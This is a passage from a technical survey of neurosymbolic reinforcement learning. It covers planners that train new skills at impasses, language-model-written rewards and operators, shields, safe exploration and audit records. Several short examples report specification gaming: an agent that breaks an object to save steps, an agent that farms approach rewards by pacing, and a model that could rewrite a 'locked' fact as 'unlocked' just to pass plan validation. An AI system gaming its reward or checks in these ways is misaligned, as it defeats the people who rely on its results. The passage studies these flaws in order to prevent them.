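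SPOTTER has no per-step penalty, but its discounting also favors shorter routes. At its discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.84 at the start of the 18-step route and 0.75 at the start of the 30-step route.

A penalty of more than 12 points for breaking the object would reverse the choice. In general, without discounting, the penalty has to exceed the number of steps that the damage saves, so a builder should set it well above the longest detour that seems worth taking. The harder part is thinking of the object beforehand and supplying a way to detect when it breaks.

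Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in SCALAR. The stop condition checks that a skill has produced the facts it should add, but the system only assumes that the skill has removed the right ones, because the reward doesn't limit how much material the agent uses. Training skills in sequence discourages waste if a later skill needs the material. RAPid-Learn's penalty for dead ends has the same limit. Both methods protect only what the task requires, so they wouldn't protect a vase or a neighbour's fence, which isn't needed for the pogo stick.

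A narrow reward can also deprive the agent of useful experience. In Craftax, ordinary reinforcement learners earn rewards for every kind of achievement and pick up some fighting ability. SCALAR's agent practises only what its goal requires, and its plan for entering the dungeon doesn't include fighting zombies. It entered the dungeon in 58% of attempts, while the ordinary learners did so in 77% to 97%. On the deeper goal of reaching the Gnomish Mines, which explicitly requires killing eight orcs, SCALAR succeeded in 9% of attempts and the others never did.

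### A learned skill that made the next step fail

In another of RAPid-Learn's tests, rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, and the agent must first place a tree tap in front of it. The operator for extracting rubber fails, so the learner practises until the agent gets the rubber. The next operator in the original plan, breaking the tree, also fails because the rubber tree is unbreakable. The agent eventually learned to overcome both impasses and finished the task.

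The −350 penalty was meant to prevent a skill from succeeding at the expense of later steps, but it did not apply here. RAPid-Learn checks whether a plan exists from the target state, and the planner uses its operators to find one. The reward was derived correctly from these operators, but one was out of date and still described the agent as able to break trees. The planner therefore found a plan, and the learner received its bonus for a state from which the next step was bound to fail.

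A more demanding test is to carry out the rest of the plan. Lorang, Goel and colleagues do this in HyGOAL, the system presented in *A Framework for Neurosymbolic Goal-Conditioned Continual Learning in Open World Environments*. Whenever the agent enters a symbolic state it hasn't checked before, the system makes a plan from there and runs it in the changed world, with learning switched off. If the agent reaches the goal, the state joins the list of training targets. If it fails, the system records the state as a dead end.

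The researchers tested HyGOAL on a simulated robot arm that moves a can from one bin to another. They made five changes to the scene, such as putting a locked door between the bins or turning off the light that the sensors needed. HyGOAL ended with a higher success rate than a version of RAPid-Learn adapted to the same task on four of the changes, including 90% against 72% for the door. It did worse when a pole blocked the arm's path, at 38% against 66%. The results varied a lot between the ten runs per method, and HyGOAL also trains its policies differently, so the comparison can't show how much the trial runs contributed.

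The check would also miss the rubber tree case. HyGOAL's list of targets starts with every state that has the failed operator's effects, and the algorithm tries out only states that aren't on the list yet. An agent that has just obtained rubber has those effects, so its state would count as a success without a trial. A builder could fix this by running the rest of the plan from those states too. That takes extra time, and on a real robot the trial could break something, so it makes sense to run it in a simulator.

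### People and language models as authors

Even in systems that derive the target, people choose the reward values. Nothing in the pogo-stick world's operators implies +1000 or −350. In other systems, such as SDRL, people also choose the target, and in some they write the whole reward. For example, the learners that Goel and colleagues compared with RAPid-Learn had first trained on a handmade reward for choosing the right action at the right time. A person can include things missing from the operators, such as the vase, and can explain the choice. But writing rewards is slow. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) notes that handmade rewards often miss subtleties that are easier to express in ordinary language. It argues that language models have learned many of these from their training text and can bring common sense into the reward.

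SCALAR is the most fully documented of the recent systems. Its language model lists skills with their effects, then writes each skill's preconditions in terms of what other skills produce. A filter discards any skill that the agent could not reach by combining skills already accepted, and any whose effects the existing skills can already achieve. For each remaining skill, the language model writes two short programs, one that detects when the skill is finished and one that computes the reward.

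Zabounidis and colleagues print such a reward for making a stone pickaxe. In outline it is

r = (increase in pickaxe level) + 0.01 × (reduction in distance to the nearest crafting table)

The second term gives the learner feedback before it has made its first pickaxe. An agent can't accumulate reward by pacing back and forth, because each step away from the table subtracts what the step towards it added. Discounting changes this only slightly. If the program had rewarded steps towards the table and ignored steps away, the agent could have collected reward indefinitely by pacing. A reader can check this in a minute, which is an advantage of writing rewards as code. But the code doesn't account for wasted wood, lost health or damage to anything else, so it has the same omissions as a derived reward.

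For the task of collecting a diamond, the language model proposed 12 operators and eight passed the filter. Once the agent had its first successes, the correction step changed the estimates of wood, stone and iron:

| Material collected before attempting the diamond | Language model's estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 19 | 9 |
| Stone | 11 | 5 |
| Iron | 3 | 1 |

Without the correction step, the share of attempts that produced a diamond fell from 88% to 67%. Success on another task, eating a plant the agent has grown, fell from 91% to zero. The plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the agent must sleep, eat and drink in the meantime. The model left this out because the game's manual doesn't explain it.

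These results come from one game, averaged over five runs, and concern errors in the operators. They don't establish how often a language model writes a reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour. An error in the reward may also be harder to notice, because SCALAR finds wrong quantities by examining successful attempts, and the generated program determines which attempts count as successful.

*Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (Lu, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) adds language models to the line of work behind SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn. When an object appears for which the planner has no operator, the language model proposes one and writes a reward that gives the learner frequent feedback. The agent no longer has to wait until it happens to move the ball. However, the decision about what to learn now comes from a model's answer instead of a search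 that anyone can repeat.

In *Intepretable Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Guidance*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues use generated rewards to train the skills of LENS, an agent that plays the Atari game *Seaquest*. The skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing for air. A language model also writes filters that remove skills that don't suit the current situation, and a higher-level policy, which can be a set of readable rules, picks among the rest. An auditor can read that oxygen is low and that the agent chose to surface. But the label "surface" doesn't guarantee that the agent learned to surface safely from the generated reward, so the reward needs a separate review.

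How much a wrong suggestion matters depends on how the system uses it. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) objects to methods that turn a language model's suggestions into hard constraints, because these work only if the suggestions are consistently right. It instead adds the suggestions to the learner's observations, so the learner can find out through practice when to ignore them. The learner can't discover that a generated reward is wrong, because the reward is its only standard for judging its actions.

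### What the planner can check in generated text

Regression gives an auditor a reason for every fact in a subgoal. For example, "hands free" is there because the agent has to pick up the key. If the fact is wrong, the auditor can correct the operator for picking up and rerun the derivation. A language model that sets a subgoal of 19 units of wood can also generate a plausible explanation, but that explanation isn't guaranteed to describe how the model arrived at 19, and asking again may produce a different number. The auditor can test the number in the game but can't trace it to a rule and fix that rule.

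A reward derived from the operators inherits every error in them, as the rubber tree showed. But an auditor who discovers the resulting failure knows to check the operators.

Checking the generated text with a planner restores part of this. A planner can establish that a proposed operator uses known predicates, that the agent can reach its preconditions, and that its effects would complete a plan to the goal. These checks are useful and repeatable, but they wouldn't correct SCALAR's wood estimate, because a plan that collects 19 units when nine would do is still valid. The operator for eating the plant would also pass, because a planner can't tell that an unwritten precondition is missing. When the other operators also come from the language model, the planner only compares parts of the model's output with each other, so it can accept a set of operators that is consistent but wrong.

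A valid plan is weak evidence that the description behind it is complete. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a system that doesn't train skills but uses a vision-language model to write the facts for a planning problem from images of a simulated household. The system revises these facts after checking a plan with a standard validator and carrying it out. In the simpler scenes, a classical planner could find a valid plan from the finished descriptions in about 95% of tasks, although the descriptions contained only 66% to 69% of the relevant facts. In the complex scenes of one of the two benchmarks, the planner succeeded in 89% of tasks with 52% of the relevant facts.

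Missing facts were more common than false ones. Of the relevant facts that the system added or revised, 3.7% were false on one benchmark and 5.5% on the other. Without the revision process and the memory that stores its lessons, these figures rose to 14.0% and 16.3%. The main experiments used GPT-4o, which newer models outperform, so current error rates may be lower.

Zhan and colleagues also separated the two sources of feedback on one benchmark:

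| Feedback used to revise the facts | Planner finds a valid plan | Relevant facts included | Goal conditions achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator only | 86.5% | 57.1% | 80.3% |
| Carrying out the plan only | 80.2% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Both | 92.6% | 62.6% | 82.1% |

The planner found plans for six percentage points more tasks with the validator alone than with execution alone, but the agent achieved no more of its goals, as the small difference in the last column is within the reported variation. Zhan and colleagues warn that revising facts by validation alone can widen the gap between the description and the environment. For example, if a plan fails because the description lists a cupboard as locked, a model can make the plan pass validation by changing the entry to unlocked, even though the cupboard is still locked.

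*PDDLCoder* (2026) applies the lesson to whole planning models. Its language model writes, analyses and revises a planning specification, much as a coding agent works on a program. A benchmark of 711 problems then runs the resulting plans in executable environments, which tests more than their grammar. PDDLCoder produced more working plans than the methods its developers adapted for comparison, but it still depends on the language model to recognise and resolve logical inconsistencies. A missing skill presents a further obstacle because it doesn't exist before training, so a tester can't run the new operator, only what comes after it.

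### Checking the task before training starts

A reviewer can test much of a learning task before training starts. These checks take little effort compared with training, and most of them apply no matter who wrote the task.

Each fact in the subgoal should have a source. For a derived subgoal, this means repeating the regression and looking for facts that are missing or that nothing in the plan requires, like the ball that the agent must face. For a generated subgoal, the log should keep the prompt, the model version and the unedited answer. It is also worth asking the model several times. If the amount of wood differs between answers, someone should measure how much is needed in the game before the learner spends hours collecting it.

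Designers should test the reward on a few invented states: the starting state, a good ending, a dead end, and an ending with some damage. The RAPid-Learn paper's formula gives −φ₂ for a dead end, but the paper later sets φ₂ to −350, which makes the reward +350. The text describes this reward as negative, so this is almost certainly a notation mistake. In a program, the same mistake would train an agent to seek dead ends whenever it couldn't find the goal quickly. Computing the reward for one dead end would reveal the error.

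To find things that could be damaged without affecting the reward, the reviewer can compare the list of predicates with what is in the environment. In a gridworld, the simulator records every object, so a program can compare the grid before and after a skill runs and report each change that the subgoal doesn't require. That would catch the broken object in the 18-step route without anyone having to anticipate it. Camera images are much harder to compare this way because half the picture may change when the robot moves, so a person will have to name the objects that matter and set a penalty for harming them.

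The last check is to put the simulator into the target state by hand and run the rest of the plan. For the blocked door, a tester moves the ball aside and lets the four existing skills fetch the key and open the door. This is worth repeating with the ball in different cells, including the one in front of the key. If the agent can no longer reach the key, the subgoal needs another fact. For the rubber tree, the tester would put rubber in the agent's inventory, place the agent at the tree and run the next operator. The tree wouldn't break, so the builder would know before training that one new skill would not be enough.

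## Training the skill within limits

Once the task has a goal and a reward, the learner starts to act, often at random at first. A bad action does no harm in a gridworld, but a robot could break something on its first attempt. A builder can use symbolic knowledge to reduce this risk, both by helping the learner find a solution in fewer attempts and by restricting what it may do during training.

### Narrowing the search

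RAPid-Learn already narrows the search by starting the learner at the failed operator, and it can use the planner's knowledge to narrow it further. In some episodes (30% at first, falling to 5%), the planner picks a new object at random and walks the agent to it before the learner begins. During exploration, the learner also favours the failed operator and any actions that appeared with the change. It favours the failed operator because that operator often works again once the agent has done something else. For example, if trees now break only for an agent that holds an axe, the solution is the new action "select axe" followed by the old action "break".

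Goel and colleagues tried two ways of favouring these actions. One raises the probability of every action on the list by the same rule. The other keeps count of what the agent has tried:

preference(a) = π(a | s) ± c √( ln t / N(a) )

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a*, *t* is the number of steps so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken the action, and *c* is a constant. The sign is plus for actions on the list and minus for all others. The adjustment shrinks as the agent repeats an action, so the actions on the list that the agent has hardly tried get the largest bonus.

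This method assumes that whatever is new in the world caused the impasse. That is a reasonable guess, but it sends the agent towards the things it knows least about. In one test, the crafting table is on fire and the agent has to put out the fire with water. Fire and water are both new objects, so the algorithm as written can send the agent right up to the fire. If the method is used on a robot, a person should review the list of new objects before the planner uses it.

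### Five changes to a crafting world

Goel and colleagues compared RAPid-Learn with two transfer methods, which learn the whole task before the change and then adapt. Policy reuse carries over the old policy, and actor-critic transfer also carries over the old value estimates. The table gives the average number of steps each method needed to adapt and its success rate afterwards, over ten runs. "Guided" is the version that counts actions. "Plain" also starts at the failed operator but explores without visiting new objects or favouring certain actions.

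| Change | Guided | Plain | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber requires a tap placed at a new kind of tree | 28,500 steps; 95% | 37,300; 91% | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Trees require an axe and the table is on fire; axe and water in the inventory | 4,020; 97% | 6,930; 98% | 176,000; 93% | 808,000; 92% |
| Trees require an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350; 95% | 1,490; 84% | 98,000; 90% | 557,000; 92% |
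| The table is on fire and the agent must find water | 8,610; 98% | 5,120; 98% | 167,000; 90% | 790,000; 94% |
| Trees yield planks by scraping and no longer yield logs | 6,820; 86% | 1,720; 96% | 68,600; 93% | 193,000; 94% |

When they converged at all, the transfer methods needed 10 to 240 times as many steps as the guided version. The plain version was also far faster than both transfer methods, and faster than the guided version in three of the five tests, so most of this gain doesn't come from the guidance. More of it seems to come from the division of labour, since the learner has to close one gap while the planner handles the rest of the task. The planner also supplies ready-made actions for walking to an object. When the researchers removed these, plain exploration failed to learn the harder fire test, so guidance may matter more when the learner has less help.

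The advantage in success rates is less certain. In the scraping test, the best version of RAPid-Learn reached 96% and policy reuse 94%, but the p-value for that difference is 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their text but mark the result as significant in their table. The plain version did best, and both guided versions scored lower than the two transfer methods, probably because the favoured actions included breaking trees, which no longer did anything. A builder has to choose a version before knowing what will change, so the best score of the three overstates the success rate to expect in practice.

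### Fast learning and its price in SPOTTER

Sarathy and colleagues tested SPOTTER on three puzzles in a row, with ten runs. The first has no ball, so the planner can nearly always solve it alone. The second is the blocked-door puzzle. The third keeps the ball, but the agent must reach a square in the far room. SPOTTER had 10,000 episodes on the first and third puzzles and 20,000 on the second. It learned to move the ball in the second puzzle and used the same skill in the third without further training.

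Three Q-learners were compared with SPOTTER, two of which had the same hand-programmed skills as it did. They converged only after 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes but eventually earned more reward than SPOTTER. Sarathy and colleagues explain that SPOTTER's hand-programmed skills need not be the most rewarding ones, and that an agent can do some tasks faster without splitting them into subgoals. They don't regard the lower reward as a serious flaw because the planner can reuse the skill for other goals. But the skill would no longer work if the door moved by one cell.

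### Practising along an imagined plan

SPOTTER's learner gets no reward until it reaches the whole subgoal. In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang and colleagues give the learner intermediate rewards that no person has to write. As a robot arm explores, the system records which facts change and turns each change into a candidate operator. It then generalises, so an arm that has picked up an apple can plan to pick up an orange without ever having done so.

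The planner links these candidates into an imagined plan, which the system translates into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, the light must eventually be on, then the arm must hold the object, and then the object must be in its place. A "reward machine" tracks the arm's progress and gives a reward at each stage. If an imagined plan brings no improvement, the system raises the cost of that plan's operators by 5%, so the planner gradually turns to other plans.

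The tests used the same can-moving task and the same five changes as the HyGOAL tests. Training stopped at a success rate of 80% or after 500,000 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded within that limit. *Breaking Task Impasses Quickly* (Lorang, 2026) gives the figures below. It states no unit for the times, but they are probably in thousands of steps.

| Change | Success, imagination | Success, best alternative | Time, imagination | Time, best alternative |
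|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 76% | 38% | 290 | 400 |
| Elevated | 100% | 88% | 98 | 180 |
| Obstacle | 71% | 65% | 385 | 370 |
| Locked door | 92% | 89% | 210 | 130 |
| Light off | 80% | 77% | 290 | 280 |

Imagination gave the higher success rate in every test, though the margin was large only for the hole. The 2025 paper reports faster adaptation with imagination in four of the five tests, but this table shows it in only two. Adaptation to the locked door was slower in both papers. The arm can't plan with a rare event, such as the door unlocking, until it has experienced it. Lorang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a reliable detector and that nothing tests the imagined operators in the real environment. A wrong operator can therefore reward the learner for useless stages until the cost assigned to it has risen far enough.

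*Breaking Task Impasses Quickly* tests a system in a driving simulator. The system first tries to recombine existing skills and trains new low-level control only if the change affects driving as a whole. It adapted to an obstacle in the road in 37 to 56 units of time, compared with 700 for the best alternative. Both methods used the full 2 million steps on ice and in the test with tyre trouble and rain. When an obstacle and ice were combined, the success rate rose from 20% to 60%.

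Lorang calls the results preliminary and counts improvements in 13 of 15 tests across the two simulators, with faster learning in 11. Those counts include ties; without them, the method performed better in 11 tests and learned faster in nine.

### Fewer trials, less evidence

Training can be shorter still. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, give the learner an extra action that hands control back to the planner. The learner gets a reward if the planner then reaches the goal, and so learns when the planner can take over. In two of three simulated environments, training took only about 150 practice runs of up to 100 steps each.

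Fewer trials mean fewer chances to do damage. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in a serious accident. Then 150 runs cause 0.15 accidents on average, while 10,000 runs cause ten. But the chance that the learner finishes training without ever encountering the accident is

0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 86% after 150 runs

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005% after 10,000 runs

The efficient learner will usually finish training with no recorded failures, so neither its learned policy nor the record available to its auditor will reflect the danger. Guided exploration can make the danger even harder to detect because it concentrates the runs on situations that the planner rates as promising.

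Shortcuts that speed up learning can also hide hazards from the learner. Li and colleagues give the policy information about only the object nearest to the robot. This helps the policy reuse what it has learned at any number of doors, but when that object is a door, the policy can't learn to avoid anything else. The researchers leave unsafe actions outside the scope of their work and suggest restricting the available actions where unsafe ones are possible.

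The best compromise is probably to run few trials in the real world and many more in a simulator, including some from starting positions that the planner would never choose. The learner can then encounter rare accidents without causing harm, provided the simulator can reproduce them.

### How a shield blocks an action

A shield is a program that sits between the learner and the world. The learner proposes an action, and the shield replaces it if it could lead to a violation of a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the researchers describe how to generate such a program automatically from a rule in temporal logic and an abstract model of the environment. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the usual building blocks of these rules, which include "next", "until" and "always". For a simple rule that some fact must never become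 true, the construction works roughly like this:

1. Mark every state of the model that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state. Repeat this until there is nothing left to mark.
3. In the remaining states, allow only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

The second step lets the shield intervene early. A car on ice may have to brake long before the obstacle, because once it is close, every action ends in a collision. The procedure also guarantees that an agent in an unmarked state always has at least one permitted action.

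The shield needs no access to the learner's internal workings, so an auditor can inspect the rule and the model without interpreting a neural network. *Follow the STARs* (2025) also treats the policy as a black box, and adds that a shield should step in only when a violation would otherwise follow. In most of the 2017 experiments, shielding also improved learning.

### A shield for the blocked door

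Suppose that the left-hand room in SPOTTER's puzzle also has an emergency exit, which must stay clear while the agent learns to move the ball. The rule is

always ¬blocked(exit)

where ¬ means "not". SPOTTER's predicate "blocked" applies to any door, so the rule needs no new symbol.

The planner's operators are too coarse to serve as the shield's model. They don't specify whether putting something down blocks a door, so a shield built on them would always prevent the agent from dropping the ball, and the agent could not finish the skill.

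A workable model has to include grid cells, the agent's heading and the object it holds. In MiniGrid, the agent drops an object into the cell directly ahead, so the shield has only one case to block:

| Agent holds | Cell ahead | Proposed action | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball or key | The cell in front of the exit | Drop | Blocks it and turns the agent instead |
| Ball or key | The cell in front of the exit | Turn | Allows it |
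| Ball or key | Any other free cell | Drop | Allows it |
| Nothing | Any | Any | Allows it |

Repeating the second step of the construction marks no further states, because an agent holding the ball can always turn away. That changes if the ball may roll one cell after landing. The shield must then also block drops into any cell from which the ball could reach the exit.

Writing such models has been a large part of the work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shields to the expertise and engineering effort they require. Its tool, Tempest, includes symbolic models for MiniGrid, the platform SPOTTER uses, so builders working on that platform can start from an existing model.

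The shield in this example also depends on the detector. If the detector misreports the agent's heading, the shield may let the agent drop the ball in front of the exit. If the same detector is used to count violations, the log will show none. A separate sensor that monitors only the exit would reveal the error.

### Shields with an incomplete model

A shield's guarantee applies to the model, and these systems train new skills because their model of the world is incomplete. The 2017 researchers argue that some approximate model of unsafe actions is necessary, though it only has to cover what matters for the rule. Even this is a strong requirement, since Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the usual assumption that safety-relevant dynamics are known is "seldom met in practice".

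Their shield works with a range of probabilities. Fewer trials leave a wider range, which makes the shield more restrictive. For example, if a few test drops put the chance of the ball rolling between 5% and 15%, and the builder accepts a 10% risk, a robust shield has to assume 15% and block the drop. More test drops might narrow the range to between 6% and 9%, and the shield could then allow the drop. The guarantee holds as long as the true probability lies within the range, which the sampling methods make highly likely but not certain.

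Other recent shields learn what counts as dangerous. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy to stay safe and lets it take over when the main policy's action would be too risky. One version estimates a model from experience and checks a limited number of steps ahead, which gives a statistical guarantee. The other estimates the danger directly, without a model. *ProSh* (2025) also works without a model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned "critic" estimates the risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. At the start of training, when the learner explores most freely, the critic has little experience to learn from.

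None of this helps with a hazard that the state description leaves out, such as a vase that no predicate covers. If a novelty might affect a safety rule, it is safer to pause training until a person has updated the model.

### Penalties instead of prohibitions

A rule can also act through the reward. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes an authority that states rules in temporal logic, using its own description of the world, which can be separate from the learner's. For example, a building manager could set a rule about the exit using a camera that the robot can't access. The learner's goals change so that it conforms to the rules "as much as possible", which is a weaker guarantee than a shield provides.

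A shield can stop the first violation, but a learner usually has to break a rule before it can learn from the penalty. SPOTTER's Q-table keeps a separate estimate for every state, so its learner might have to block the exit again for each position of the key. The learner can also accept a penalty if breaking the rule saves enough time, or exploit a flaw in the reward. While preparing the transfer methods, Goel and colleagues at first rewarded an agent for approaching trees, and it kept turning away and approaching again until its time ran out.

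Blocking an action has a disadvantage too, because the learner never sees the consequences and so doesn't learn to avoid it. The trained policy may still select dropping the ball in front of the exit, so the shield has to stay in place when the agent uses the skill. A builder can both block the action and penalise the attempt.

Prohibitions can also be wrong, especially if a system derives them from its own experience. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) uses such rules as hints. One of its methods can at most double the weight of a recommended action, and the effect fades during training. Murari and colleagues extracted rules from a small MiniGrid puzzle with one key and applied them to larger ones. On the hardest, with four keys on a 16-by-16 grid, only this method came close to the best possible result. They note that trusting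 the rules completely would amount to shielding and leave parts of the search unexplored. That is a good reason to keep learned hints soft, but it doesn't apply to a rule that protects an emergency exit, which is meant to leave some actions untried.

### Verified policies and simulators

Verified exploration aims to prove that the whole policy is safe, which is hard because checking a neural network after every update takes too much computation. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a system that avoids these checks. REVEL starts with a symbolic policy simple enough to verify and adds a neural part. It improves the combination through updates that preserve safety, finds a safe symbolic policy close to the result, and repeats the cycle. It explored safely in many tests where Constrained Policy Optimization,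 an established safe-learning method, did not. However, each round must end with a policy from the restricted symbolic class, which may not be able to express everything the neural part has learned.

Mistakes in a simulator cause no physical harm, but training there doesn't guarantee that a skill will work in the real world. A success rate of 60% on an icy road is an acceptable research result only because the road is simulated. The Spot robot that Kumar and colleagues trained practised in the real world, but it was only tuning the settings of skills it already had. A new skill learned in a simulator may depend on friction or camera images that differ in reality, so its first real trials still need a shield or a person who can stop the robot.

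| Safeguard | What happens to an unwanted action | What the model must get right | What the detector must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield with a fixed model | The shield blocks it | Every outcome that matters for the rule | The facts in the rule and the agent's current state |
| Robust shield | The shield blocks it if the worst case is too risky | A range that contains the true probabilities | The same facts, during sampling as well as use |
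| Learned backup policy | The backup takes over | The estimated risk | The observations behind that estimate |
| Temporal-logic reward | It earns the learner less | Nothing, but the reward doesn't guarantee prevention | Whether the agent has broken the rule |
| Verified exploration | The policy stays within a class proved safe | The behaviour that the proof assumes | The state that the policy acts on |
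| Simulation | It happens without real damage | Any physics that affects the skill or its hazards | Simulated readings that resemble real ones |

### What the training record should keep

Without a record of how training ended, an auditor can't tell whether a skill met its success criteria or reached the training limit first. RAPid-Learn normally stops training after 96 successes in the last 100 episodes, with an average reward of at least 900. If it reaches its limit of 100,000 episodes first, it still returns the policy and adds it to the agent's skills. The algorithm in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* also returns its new operator whether or not the learner reached 80%.

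The example below uses SPOTTER's published settings for the second puzzle. The entries about the exit and its shield are invented.

| Entry | Blocked door |
|---|---|
| Task | The subgoal, the reward and the impasse that led to them |
| Versions | Gridworld, detector, operators, learning code and random seeds |
| Where training took place | Simulator only; known differences from the real room |
| Exploration | Random actions fall from 90% towards 5%; no favoured objects or actions |
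| Amount of training | Up to 20,000 episodes per run, including failed and abandoned runs |
| Coverage | How often the agent visited each symbolic state, and which positions of the ball and key never occurred |
| Safety rule and model | The exit must stay clear; the model assumes that the ball doesn't roll |
| Shield interventions | State, proposed action and replacement for each one |
| Violations | Readings from the separate sensor at the exit |
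| Reason for stopping | Target reached or limit reached, with the success rate at that point |
| Saved policies | The final policy and earlier versions, with their scores |

The timing of the shield's interventions is as useful as their number. Frequent interventions are normal early in training, when the learner is acting mostly at random. If they are still frequent at the end, the policy depends on the shield, and the builder should either train the policy further with a penalty for each blocked attempt or record that the skill must never run without the shield.

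## Checking the symbolic description of a learned skill

Training produces a policy, but the planner can't use it without an operator that describes the skill's preconditions and effects. The effects come from the subgoal that defined the training task. The system still has to work out the preconditions, which specify where the skill can start. The planner will leave out a useful skill if the preconditions are too narrow, and will send the agent into situations where the skill fails if they are too broad.

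### How SPOTTER finds preconditions

SPOTTER infers the preconditions from the learner's Q-table. The table gives each raw state a value, which is high if the learner expects to reach the subgoal soon. Sarathy and colleagues search these values in three steps:

1. Take each complete symbolic state that the planner can reach from the start. Keep it if the raw states that match it have an average value above 0.9.
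2. Compare it with the symbolic states that the agent visited during training. For each one, write down only the facts on which the two agree.
3. If the raw states that match this shorter list also average above 0.9, keep the list as a possible set of preconditions and shorten it further in the same way.

For example, the skill may work both when the agent faces the key and when it faces a wall. The two symbolic states differ in what the agent is facing, so the shared list omits it, and the new operator applies in both cases. Every list starts from a state the planner can reach, so the planner can always get to a state where the operator applies. The search can stop at any time, but stopping early leaves long lists that match few states.

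### What the average hides

An average can hide a bad starting state. Suppose that ten raw states match a list, nine with a value of 1 and one with a value of 0.05:

(9 × 1 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.905

The list passes, but the average counts all ten states equally, and plans don't reach them equally often. If the previous skill in a plan always leaves the agent in the tenth state, the new skill may fail nearly every time. A list that matches more states can pass with more failures among them. With 1,000 states, 99 could have a value of 0 as long as the rest had a value of 1.

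The same threshold can reject a perfectly reliable skill. SPOTTER's exploration stops when the agent reaches a plannable state, so the learner earns its reward of 1 only once. If a skill is certain to reach the subgoal on its 12th step, the discount factor of 0.99 applies to the 11 steps before the reward:

0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895

A skill that takes 11 steps has a value of about 0.904 and passes, but one that takes 12 steps does not. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would admit the 12-step skill. It would also admit a list with nine perfect states and one from which the skill always fails, because their average value is 0.9.

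Moving the threshold can't solve this, because a value of 0.05 could mean that the skill rarely succeeds from that state, that it succeeds after about 300 steps, or that the learner has hardly practised there. Sarathy and colleagues tested SPOTTER only in deterministic puzzles, and note that environments with randomness would need a more robust measure of confidence in an operator.

A builder could look at the lowest value instead of the average, and measure success by running the skill without discounting. The lowest value is a strict criterion, since one rarely visited state can block a whole list, but it identifies the state that most needs testing.

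### Nine thousand operators for one skill

SPOTTER normally gives the planner a new operator as soon as a list of preconditions passes. In a second experiment, Sarathy and colleagues let it keep learning on the blocked-door puzzle for 50,000 episodes and logged its new operators every 50 episodes. One learner produced 9,049 different operators by episode 29,500 and none after that. The operators all had the same policy and effects, and differed only in their preconditions.

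The first precondition lists that passed quickly gave way to shorter ones. This stalled a little after episode 10,000, because even shorter lists would have matched states that the agent had rarely visited. After the agent explored more, shorter lists began to pass again. By episode 30,000, almost every early operator had a more general replacement that needed only some of the same preconditions.

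Sarathy and colleagues call the general operators strictly better and suggest running SPOTTER for longer before adding any to the planner. A general operator is better only if the skill also works in the extra states it covers, and the average is weak evidence that it does.

A person could read any one of these operators, but at a minute each, all 9,049 would take about 150 hours. Even a single operator can be hard going. The supplement to the paper prints one with 145 preconditions, of which 128 concern objects with names like "obj0013", presumably pieces of floor and wall. Sorting the facts by predicate makes the list much easier to follow:

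| Subject of the preconditions | Number of facts | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is facing | 69 | It faces object 15 and nothing else |
| What is in the same room as the agent | 68 | It is in the left-hand room |
| Everything else | 8 | It holds the key, and the door is locked |

So the 145 facts reduce to about four. The planner can't shorten the list itself because it lacks the rule that an agent faces only one thing at a time. A separate program with a few such rules could print the short version beside the full one.

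A flaw that is easy to miss among 145 lines is also easier to see in the short version. The operator applies only when the agent faces object 15, which has no obvious connection with moving a ball. That condition probably comes from where the agent happened to practise.

An auditor sometimes needs to read the other operators to understand a description. For example, SPOTTER's subgoal requires the agent to face the ball after clearing the doorway. This odd requirement exists because one version of the "go to an object" operator starts with the agent facing something else, and its preconditions name that thing. The agent has just put down the ball, so it is facing the ball when it sets off for the key.

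### The cost of leaving facts unknown

A standard operator leaves every fact it doesn't mention unchanged. SPOTTER's learned operators make those facts unknown, so after the agent has moved the ball, the planner can rely only on the seven facts in the subgoal.

This accurately describes what the learner practised. Its reward depended only on the subgoal, so training did not require the other facts to remain unchanged. To guarantee that a fact stays the same, a skill would have to store its starting state and compare it with the current one, but SPOTTER's learned skills act and stop based only on the current state. Sarathy and colleagues leave operators that preserve facts to future work.

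This caution limits the planner. Suppose a second door is clear at the start. Once a plan includes moving the ball, whether that door is clear becomes unknown, so the planner can't plan a route there, even if the ball never comes near the door. Learned operators are also hard to chain together. After the first operator, only seven facts are known, but the printed operator needs 145.

The agent can recover the missing facts when it acts, because the detector scans the whole scene again after each skill. But then it may have to carry out part of a task before it finds out whether it can finish, which is a problem if that part uses up materials or can't be undone.

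RAPid-Learn attaches the learned policy to the operator that failed but keeps that operator's old description, which may omit effects of the new policy. Goel and colleagues leave writing a new operator to future work and note that this is difficult when the policy is a neural network. The old operator for extracting rubber, for example, adds one unit of rubber and changes nothing else, but the new policy first places a tree tap in the world. If that removes the tap from the inventory, the planner will keep making plans that use a tap the agent no longer has.

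A reasonable middle course is for a tester to run the skill many times and record which facts never change. The planner can then treat those facts as probably unchanged, with the number of runs stored beside each one, and treat the rest as unknown.

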